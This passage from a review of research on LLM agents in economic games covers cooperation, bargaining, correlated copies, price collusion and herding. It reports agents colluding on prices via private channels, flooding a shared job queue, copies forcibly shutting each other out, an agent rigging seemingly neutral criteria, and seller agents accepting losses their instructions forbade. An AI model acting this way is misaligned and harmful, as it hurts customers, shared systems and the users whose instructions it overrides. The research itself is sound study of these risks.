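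In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when rock meets paper. This changes the equilibrium from playing each move a third of the time to playing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models still played each move about a third of the time. When both players make this mistake, their scores still average zero, so the scores don't reveal it. An opponent who noticed could play paper every time and gain two-thirds of a point per round on average.

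Georgousis and colleagues also renamed the actions without changing the payoffs, but the published scores for that version do not fit its stated payoffs. Several models averaged 96 against copies of themselves, when mutual cooperation would have given them 64.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) proposes a sharper test, in which the payoffs leave only one sensible answer. In the repeated dilemma, cooperation is strictly dominant. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 is profitable. The scoring labels a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its decisions fit the new payoffs, and as following the script if at most 30% do.

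### The story around the numbers

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on realistic scenarios structured as games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, and others are games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but both lose most if neither does. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to these scenarios, equilibrium choices rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and choices that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6 points. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models defected.

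The numbers may have helped the models calculate, or they may have made the scenario look like a textbook exercise with a known answer. Stating the same gains in the story's own terms, such as money or working hours, would help separate these effects.

Reasoning can make a model less sensitive to wording. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In this version, one player gets a larger prize for one of the outcomes. When the payoffs favoured one action, models that reasoned before answering behaved much the same across 12 versions of the prompt. Statistical tests found differences between prompts in only 3 of 42 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

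But stable play can still be poor. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it gave the same answer in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompts in which it was the Row player and one action was favoured. An opponent can easily beat such a predictable player in matching pennies. When models answered immediately, some hardly reacted to the other player's prize. As the Column player, Qwen3.8 chose Left 56% of the time at one prize level and 52% of the time at another twice as high.

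### Less cooperation in reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) began with a one-shot, four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

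They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again running each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points to divide.

| Models, ordinary → reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation | Dictator game, share given |
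|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell over time and the whole group earned less.

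In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which they could reward and punish each other. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to add one token to another member's total or remove three. Full cooperation earned each agent 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

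| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini with different game parameters and a more story-like prompt, and the contrast between the two models largely remained.

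### Better reasoning or a different goal?

One explanation is that the reasoning models were better at noticing that defection is dominant. If so, the ordinary models were trying to maximise their own points and made a mistake. Another is that the reasoning models took the goal of maximising points more literally, while the ordinary models cared about the other players or about seeming considerate. In that case, the ordinary models cooperated because their preferences differed from those of the reasoning models.

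Neither study told the models to maximise their points, so a literal reading of the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Li and Shirado's prompts called preferable strategies "uncertain", and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, so the models had to supply one. In one example of the reasoning steps GPT-4o generated, the last step included ensuring self-interest. Such reasoning can add a selfish goal as well as work out how to achieve it.

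The dictator game provides some evidence for a change of goal. Ordinary models could hardly have missed that keeping more points earns more, whatever anyone else does, yet all four reasoning models gave away less than the ordinary models did. The reasoning models still gave away between 28% and 42% of their points, so they were not simply maximising their own score.

o1 gave 8 percentage points less than GPT-4o in the dictator game but cooperated 79 percentage points less in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger drop in cooperation could be because o1 reasoned better about dominance or because it expected less cooperation from its partner. A player that wants equal outcomes would share in the dictator game but might defect in the dilemma if it expected its partner to defect, since cooperating would leave it with nothing and the partner with 300 points.

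Some of the ordinary models' cooperation looks like an error. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote an explanation in which Llama 3.3 70B contributes everything to maximise the group's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, although the explanation also mentions that others might reward Llama. In another explanation, o1-mini correctly calculates that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in that round. Both explanations refer to the agent's own payoff, but they differ on how contributing would affect it. These are single examples, and a model's written reasons may not be what caused its choice.

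Comparing the dictator and ultimatum games is another way to separate generosity from strategy. The other player can refuse the offer only in the ultimatum game, so even a selfish proposer has a reason to offer something there. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game. The others may still have reasoned strategically, because a model that already gives half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more.

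A more direct experiment would compare how each model plays when told to maximise its own points, when told to maximise the group's total, and when given no goal. If GPT-4o still cooperated in a one-shot dilemma when told to maximise only its own points, its cooperation would be an error. If o1 contributed fully when told to maximise the group's total, its usual defection would reflect the goal it adopts by default. Letting the model move second, after its partner has cooperated, would also rule out the possibility that it defects because it expects its partner to defect.

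A recorded defection may not be a choice, as with Kimi K2 Thinking's empty answers. In the experiments in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the software also records a defection if it cannot read a model's answer after one retry.

Reasoning does not reliably lead to defection. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking cooperated in 96%. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, although the high-effort result comes from a single run. Georgousis and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated fully with its copies with or without thinking, while Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated less even without thinking. Affonso also found that cooperation differed between developers and between model generations.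 How developers trained a model seems to matter at least as much as whether it reasons before it answers.

### Training a model on a utility function

If models supply their own goals, a developer might prefer to train a goal into them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They solved simple economic games for two kinds of player: *homo economicus*, which cares only about its own payoff, and *homo moralis*, which also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each player's reasoning and choices.

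In the standard form of this moral utility, which Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 2013, a player who chooses x against an opponent's y values the outcome at

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π is the player's own payoff and κ is the weight on the moral question. In the prisoner's dilemma tabulated at the start, cooperating against a defector is then worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 3 − 2κ. Cooperation is therefore dominant if κ is above 1/2, even though the player places no value on the other's points.

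The original GPT-4o often cooperated too much and responded little to changes in the payoffs. The two fine-tuned versions, one self-interested and one moral, played more consistently in a prisoner's dilemma with sequential moves, a trust game and an ultimatum game. They had been trained on these kinds of game, so their behaviour elsewhere is more informative. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both endorsed saving the larger number of people. But the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were.

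Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices for two competing firms, a setting in which language models sometimes collude. One prompt implicitly encouraged collusion and the other emphasised competition. Prices differed most between the two prompts for the original GPT-4o and least for the moral version, so training on an explicit utility seems to have reduced the effect of framing.

However, the moral version may not have learned the formula. It set the lowest prices when the prompt encouraged collusion and went well below the equilibrium price when the prompt emphasised competition. A firm that sets its price as if both firms would charge it should charge more than a selfish firm, because both firms profit from the higher price. The low prices would make sense if the model also gave weight to customers' interests, or if it had learned a more general idea of fairness.

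### Bargaining with a stated limit

Errors are easier to identify when the prompt states both a goal and a strict limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, which left room for a deal on 400 of the products. The agents had up to ten rounds and made binding offers through software commands, separately from their messages.

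The agents had instructions to maximise their gains and never to accept a loss. In the table, an agent's share is the part it gained of the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum when a deal was possible. For example, if the seller's minimum is $60, the buyer's maximum is $100 and they agree on $90, the seller's share is 75%. The last column shows how often the seller accepted a price below its minimum when no deal could benefit both sides.

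| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Losing deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

The reasoning model o3 got the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals (86.4%), even though it conceded fastest as a buyer.

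Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to high opening offers, well-judged concessions and patience. The evidence for each is limited because there were only five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well as o3 when selling, while conceding the least. The prompt also recommended aggressive opening offers, so o3 may have done better partly because it followed this advice more closely.

The losing deals were rare on average but concentrated in certain pairings. When no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. These figures are exactly five times the models' averages across all five opponents (2.3% and 1.9%), so neither model accepted such a loss against the other four, and a test against only weaker opponents would have missed the problem.

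These sellers may have miscalculated, or they may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable. Either way, the deals were errors from the owner's point of view, because the prompt had ruled them out. In a similar example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer's agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, although the user had hoped to pay $500.

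## When many agents run on the same model

An agent's results can depend on which models it meets, as with GPT-4.1 and o3. It may often meet copies of itself, because competing firms can buy agents from the same developer. Copies given similar prompts have similar policies, so they tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes.

In a mixed group, some members ask for too much and others for too little, so part of the error cancels out. Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 60 requests a minute, and each agent sends one request in half of all minutes. If they decide independently, the total averages 50 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 5, and exceeds 60 in about 2% of minutes. If they all make the same decision, the total still averages 50, but it is either 0 or 100 in any given minute, so they overload the server half the time.

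Even a weak correlation makes overloads common. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, the variance of the total is 25(1 + 99ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 5 to 16.5, and the agents then overload the server in roughly a quarter of minutes. Increasing the number of agents and the server's capacity in proportion doesn't help. With 10,000 agents and room for 6,000 requests, overloads would practically never happen if the agents were independent, but would still happen about a quarter of the time with a correlation of 0.1.

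Copies can still choose differently unless their policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. Their choices also shift together when something they have all read, such as a notice that the queue is long, changes every copy's policy.

### Branch names, a job queue and simultaneous defection

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of Claude agents making similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although the prompt had suggested no subject. In another group, each agent had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light,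 or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents in this group with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

Duplicate names do little harm, but the same tendency can bring down a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

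Similarity may not be the main cause of this failure. An agent that asks more often probably gets more slots whatever the others do, so the queue is a social dilemma, and a group of quite different selfish agents might also have flooded it. Running the same queue with a mixture of models would show how much sharing a model contributes to the flooding. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a less uniform outcome in a contest for cheap computing time, where two agents could end up speeding up each other's jobs and delaying everyone else's. Instructions to be fair often failed when nothing in the environment enforced them.

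Similarity matters more directly in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A player gains by defecting first only if its partner defects later. With the payoffs tabulated at the start, a player who cooperates for eight of ten rounds and then defects earns 20 points against a partner who waits until round 10. Against a copy with the same plan, it earns 18, less than the 19 each would get if both waited until round 10. A model choosing when to defect therefore has to allow for a copy choosing the same round.

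### Why competition should keep prices low

In a market, the same difficulty in getting ahead of rivals can benefit sellers at their customers' expense. Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which firms set prices at the same time and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs them 10, and 100 customers split evenly when prices are equal. If both charge 15, each earns 250. A firm that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all the customers and earns 499. Undercutting raises a firm's profit in this way whenever the shared price is clearly above cost, so in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge cost or a cent or two more.

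Firms that compete repeatedly can sustain higher prices, because rivals can punish a price cut later. Suppose n firms share the maximum joint profit equally, and any cut leads to prices at cost from then on. A firm that undercuts gets nearly the whole joint profit for one round and then nothing. Keeping the high price is better if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two firms, 67% for three and 87.5% for eight. Collusion should therefore be harder in larger groups.

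Anthropic ran Bertrand games with three to eight agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

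Anthropic describes this matching as collusion too, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because firms with the same costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The evidence would be stronger if the published results showed how far above 10 the price was.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as pricing managers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) compared the prices set by two GPT-4 agents with exact benchmarks. The agents' firms sell slightly different products, so a firm that charges a little more than its rival keeps some customers, and even the one-round Nash price is above cost. With a cost of 1, the Nash price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is 1.92. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could see the last 100 rounds and their own notes. They did not know the demand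 formula or that the competitor was a program, and they could communicate only through prices.

Every prompt told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One version repeated this aim, while another encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the Nash level, but the version that repeated the aim led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. When the researchers asked, agents given this version also said that undercutting sells more, so the sentence about it in the other prompt contained no new information.

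The result also held for GPT-5.2. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with that model in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the firms earned about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. In auctions, GPT-4 agents often bid well below an item's value when the prompt stressed that low bids are more profitable, but they bid close to the full value when it stressed that high bids win.

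### Strategy or shared habit?

High prices hurt customers whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If firms keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish a cut, a regulator could make it harder for them to observe each other's prices. If the models simply tend to charge high prices, the developer would need to change the model or the prompt.

Some of the agents' notes suggest that they feared punishment. Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting. The sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's price by 0.039 on average, and the one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but the effects are small compared with the 0.92 gap between cost and the monopoly price. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans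 mentioned a price war.

Prices also tended to follow the rival's previous price, as they would if agents punished price cuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same pattern in an agent whose goal covered only the current round, so it had no reason to punish anyone. A firm that maximises only its current profit already matches 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut.

The results in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) are better explained by strategy. Pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged about 22% more than the competitive price. Pairs with a short horizon charged the competitive price, and mixed pairs charged about 10% above it. Theory predicts this pattern, because the threat of future punishment can't deter an agent that ignores the future. Fish and colleagues found no such effect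 when they told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under a similar prompt without the instruction. But an agent can slightly prefer earlier profits and still care enough about later ones to collude.

A more direct test is to force a price cut and see whether the rival punishes it. Tran and Yu copied a running market, lowered one firm's price by 10% in the copy, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the whole cut, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched only 37% of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Multiplying all amounts of money by ten should make no strategic difference, but it changed the relative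 prices of six of the seven agents that used the researchers' main prompt, apparently because the size of the numbers influenced them.

The clearest example of habit comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which used markets with four firms and the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Gemini firms opened at a price of 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini firms, the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned 0.034 per round. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.49. Fear of punishment can't justify staying at 3.00, because each firm would have earned more, 0.08 per round, even in a permanent price war at the Nash price.

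Tran and Yu also show that training can produce a cartel that exists only between copies. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against a scripted rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. Two copies of the trained model then charged twice their cost, and in four of nine training runs, a copy that cut its price by 10% lost money because the other matched the cut. They trained another version against Tit-for-Tat. Two copies of that version also charged twice their cost, but neither responded when the other cut its price. The two pairs' prices and profits were nearly identical, so a regulator who looked only at those would not see that only one pair punished price cuts.

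### Markets with different models

If shared habits keep prices high, mixing models might lower them. Lee ran each combination in the table 20 times for 200 rounds. The index is 0 when firms earn the Nash profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. It can be negative when prices are so high that customers leave the market.

| The four firms | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
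|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The market with one firm of each kind was close to competitive, but the market with two Gemini and two Claude firms was more collusive than the all-Gemini or all-Claude market. Across all the mixed markets, the average index was 0.31, not significantly below the 0.40 for single-model markets. Gemini's high opening price seems to have raised prices in some mixed markets. Once a market had settled, Gemini and Claude firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about a fifth of the time. DeepSeek firms took advantage by charging slightly less than their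 Gemini rivals, and earned more.

The kind of difference between agents also matters. Keppo and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model charged 21% above the competitive price, almost as much as two equal models. When only one firm had good access to price data, the markup fell to 7%. Five equal agents had a markup of only 3%, which is consistent with collusion being harder in larger groups, but three agents had reached 36%.

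### Three copies with incompatible goals

Copies can also come into conflict when their instructions differ. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software system, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, and only one language could win. Each model tested played 120 episodes of up to four hours. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution.

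Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. These figures describe only how episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve such conflicts doesn't simply improve with other capabilities, since more capable models can also use force sooner.

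Although the agents shared a model, they did not recognise that they had a common problem. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was following its own instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes they later chose a language by holding a performance contest, and the losing agents gave way. The agent working in Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents' users did not get the language they had asked for, so a truce can be good for the shared system and still leave most users dissatisfied.

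### Should copies cooperate because they are copies?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in a 1983 column in *Scientific American* that players who know they reason alike should cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They will reach the same answer, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. He called this superrationality. The argument does not require the players to care about each other or to meet again.

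Cooperating can look better even if the two agents' choices do not always match. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability m that its partner will make the same choice it does. With the payoffs in the table at the start, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2m and defecting has one of 3 − 2m, so cooperating looks better if m is above 3/4.

The dominance argument against this calculation is that the agent's choice may be good evidence of what its copy will do, but does not affect what the copy does. Whichever move the copy makes, the agent earns 1 point more by defecting. Someone who accepts this argument can agree that pairs of cooperators do better than pairs of defectors and still see no reason to cooperate.

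According to the reply, an agent should hold the copy's move fixed when it compares its options, while Hofstadter thinks it should hold fixed the fact that both players reason in the same way. His view is most plausible for exact copies that receive the same input and use no randomness, because they will either both cooperate or both defect.

Language models usually sample their answers, so two copies can share a policy and still make different moves. If one copy cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first copy's expected score is 2q + 1 − p, so raising p alone lowers it. But if both have the same policy, q equals p and each copy's expected score is 1 + p, which is highest when both always cooperate. A developer who sets the policy for every copy and wants to maximise their average score should therefore choose cooperation. It is less clear that one copy, partway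 through a game, has the same reason to cooperate.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical example in which the link has a real effect through training. Two sellers take their prices from the same model, and the developer later retrains it on their results. In each round, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges. But if both sellers always receive the same recommendation, the training data contain only rounds in which both charge the high price or both charge the low one. Sellers earn more when both charge the high price, so retraining favours it. The model ends up recommending high prices as long as it initially recommends each price sometimes. When the recommendations reflect the model's preference less reliably, the sellers' prices differ more often, and below a certain level of reliability low prices are the only stable result. In this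 theory, setting the temperature near zero to get consistent answers therefore makes collusion more likely.

People do not seem to find Hofstadter's argument compelling. He put a one-shot dilemma to 20 friends, each making a single choice that was played against everyone else's, and 14 defected. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, though everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of questions for language models about problems of this kind, including games against similar agents. The more capable models of the time tended to favour treating one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. But answers to such questions don't show how a model would play.

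The pricing experiments do not test superrationality either, because Fish and colleagues' agents did not know that they were facing a copy. A suitable test would use a one-shot dilemma, keep the payoffs the same throughout, and tell the model that its partner is an exact copy with the same prompt, a different model, or a program that has already chosen at random. The researchers would also need to ask the model what it expects its partner to do. If the model cooperated only with a copy, even when told to maximise its own points, that would be evidence of superrational reasoning. If it cooperated equally often with the random program, a general habit of cooperating would be the better explanation.

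## Public signals, herding and cascades

Agents with different models and prompts can also make the same choice if each can see what the others chose, for example from a popularity count or another public signal. An agent herds when it follows others' visible choices instead of its own information. Two economic models from 1992 show that herding can be rational for each agent but bad for the group.

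### Why a rational agent ignores its own signal

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model agents who decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new kind of seed. Beforehand, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each agent sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them, and has a private signal about whether adopting is right, which is correct, say, 70% of the time.

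The first agent follows its signal. If it adopts, the second agent can infer that the first signal was favourable. The second agent then adopts if its own signal is also favourable, and tosses a coin if its signal is unfavourable, because the two signals cancel out.

Now suppose that the first two agents have both adopted and the third has an unfavourable signal. If adopting is right, the probability of two adoptions is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If adopting is wrong, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The third agent's own signal has probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. By Bayes's rule, the probability that adopting is right is therefore

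0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57.

The third agent should adopt despite its unfavourable signal. It would also have adopted with a favourable one, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later agent. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

With these signals, a cascade has begun after two choices in 79% of cases and after ten choices in more than 99.9%. About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice. An agent far down the line is therefore right about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% it would achieve using its own signal alone, even though the signals of the agents ahead of it would make the answer almost certain if they were pooled.

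*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an extreme example in which a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. A is initially 51% likely to be better. Ninety-nine people have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels out the first, so she goes by the initial odds and picks A, and everyone else follows. If she had acted on her own signal, the third person would have learned of it and chosen B. Banerjee calls this harm to later choosers a herd externality.

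Agents who don't yet know their place in line may therefore all prefer a rule that keeps the first few from seeing each other's choices. In the 70% example, suppose the first eleven agents choose without seeing any others' choices, and later agents see all eleven. The majority of the eleven is right 92% of the time, so every later agent can be right at least that often by following it. The first eleven each lose at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy by not seeing earlier choices.

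Cascades are also fragile, because the thousandth agent to join has no more evidence than the first. Suppose an unfavourable public report, as accurate as one private signal, lowers the odds in favour of adopting from about 3:1 to 1.3:1. An agent with an unfavourable signal of its own now rejects, so choices reveal private signals again. For signals that are 75% accurate, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public reports, 86% with an average of one report per thousand agents, and 98% with an average of ten.

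In this model, a cascade can start even if agents see only the number of adoptions minus rejections, rather than the whole history. But the argument assumes that the early choices reflect independent signals. Copies of one language model that read the same text have little independent information, so a count of their choices is weaker evidence than the same count from a varied group. An agent that sees only the count can't tell which kind of group produced it.

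### The Music Lab with language models

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied herding among people in the Music Lab, an online experiment they published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Those in eight separate "worlds" saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, while those in a ninth saw no counts. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts.

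In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 13 language models. They used an AI music generator to write 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that the models knew from training how popular a song was. The agents read titles and lyrics but heard no music. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

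An agent first saw all 48 titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each song. The software updated the counts before the next agent's turn. Each model played in 17 worlds, with 168,480 agents across all the models:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts beside titles in random order
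- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top

Popularity could therefore affect both which songs an agent read and what it decided after reading them. A song that no agent picked from the list could not gain recommendations, however good its lyrics were.

Hashemi and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the songs' market shares in each influence world differed from those under independent judgment. A song's market share is its share of all the recommendations in a world. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Strong influence increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

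They also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and conditions. For the eight non-reasoning models under strong influence, it averaged 0.0292. Over 48 songs, this means about 70% of the recommendations in one world would have to move to other songs to match the shares in another. For two random halves of the independent world, the figure is about 7%. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences as groups, but early recommendations largely overrode these preferences.

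The ratios of nine and four may exaggerate how much more the models herded than people did. KL divergence is especially large when a world favours a song that was unpopular in independent choices. If half of all recommendations go to a song with an independent share of 2%, that song adds 1.6 to the divergence, compared with 2.8 if its independent share was 0.2%. The models' independent choices were more concentrated than people's, so more of their songs probably had tiny independent shares. The gap was smaller when measured by unpredictability. Reasoning models were only modestly above people on average, and non-reasoning models were at a little more than twice the human level.

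### Early leaders and self-correction

The first few agents had a large effect. The table shows the correlations between the songs' market shares in the influence worlds and in the independent world, and between the recommendations of the first 30 agents and those of all later agents in the same world.

| Population | Weak: independent world | Weak: first 30 | Strong: independent world | Strong: first 30 |
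|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Agents with the same tastes would agree even without herding, so a high correlation with the first 30 is not enough to show herding. Shared tastes may explain much of GPT-5's result, since its worlds also stayed close to its independent choices. They can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, even though that ranking was largely unrelated to the model's independent choices.

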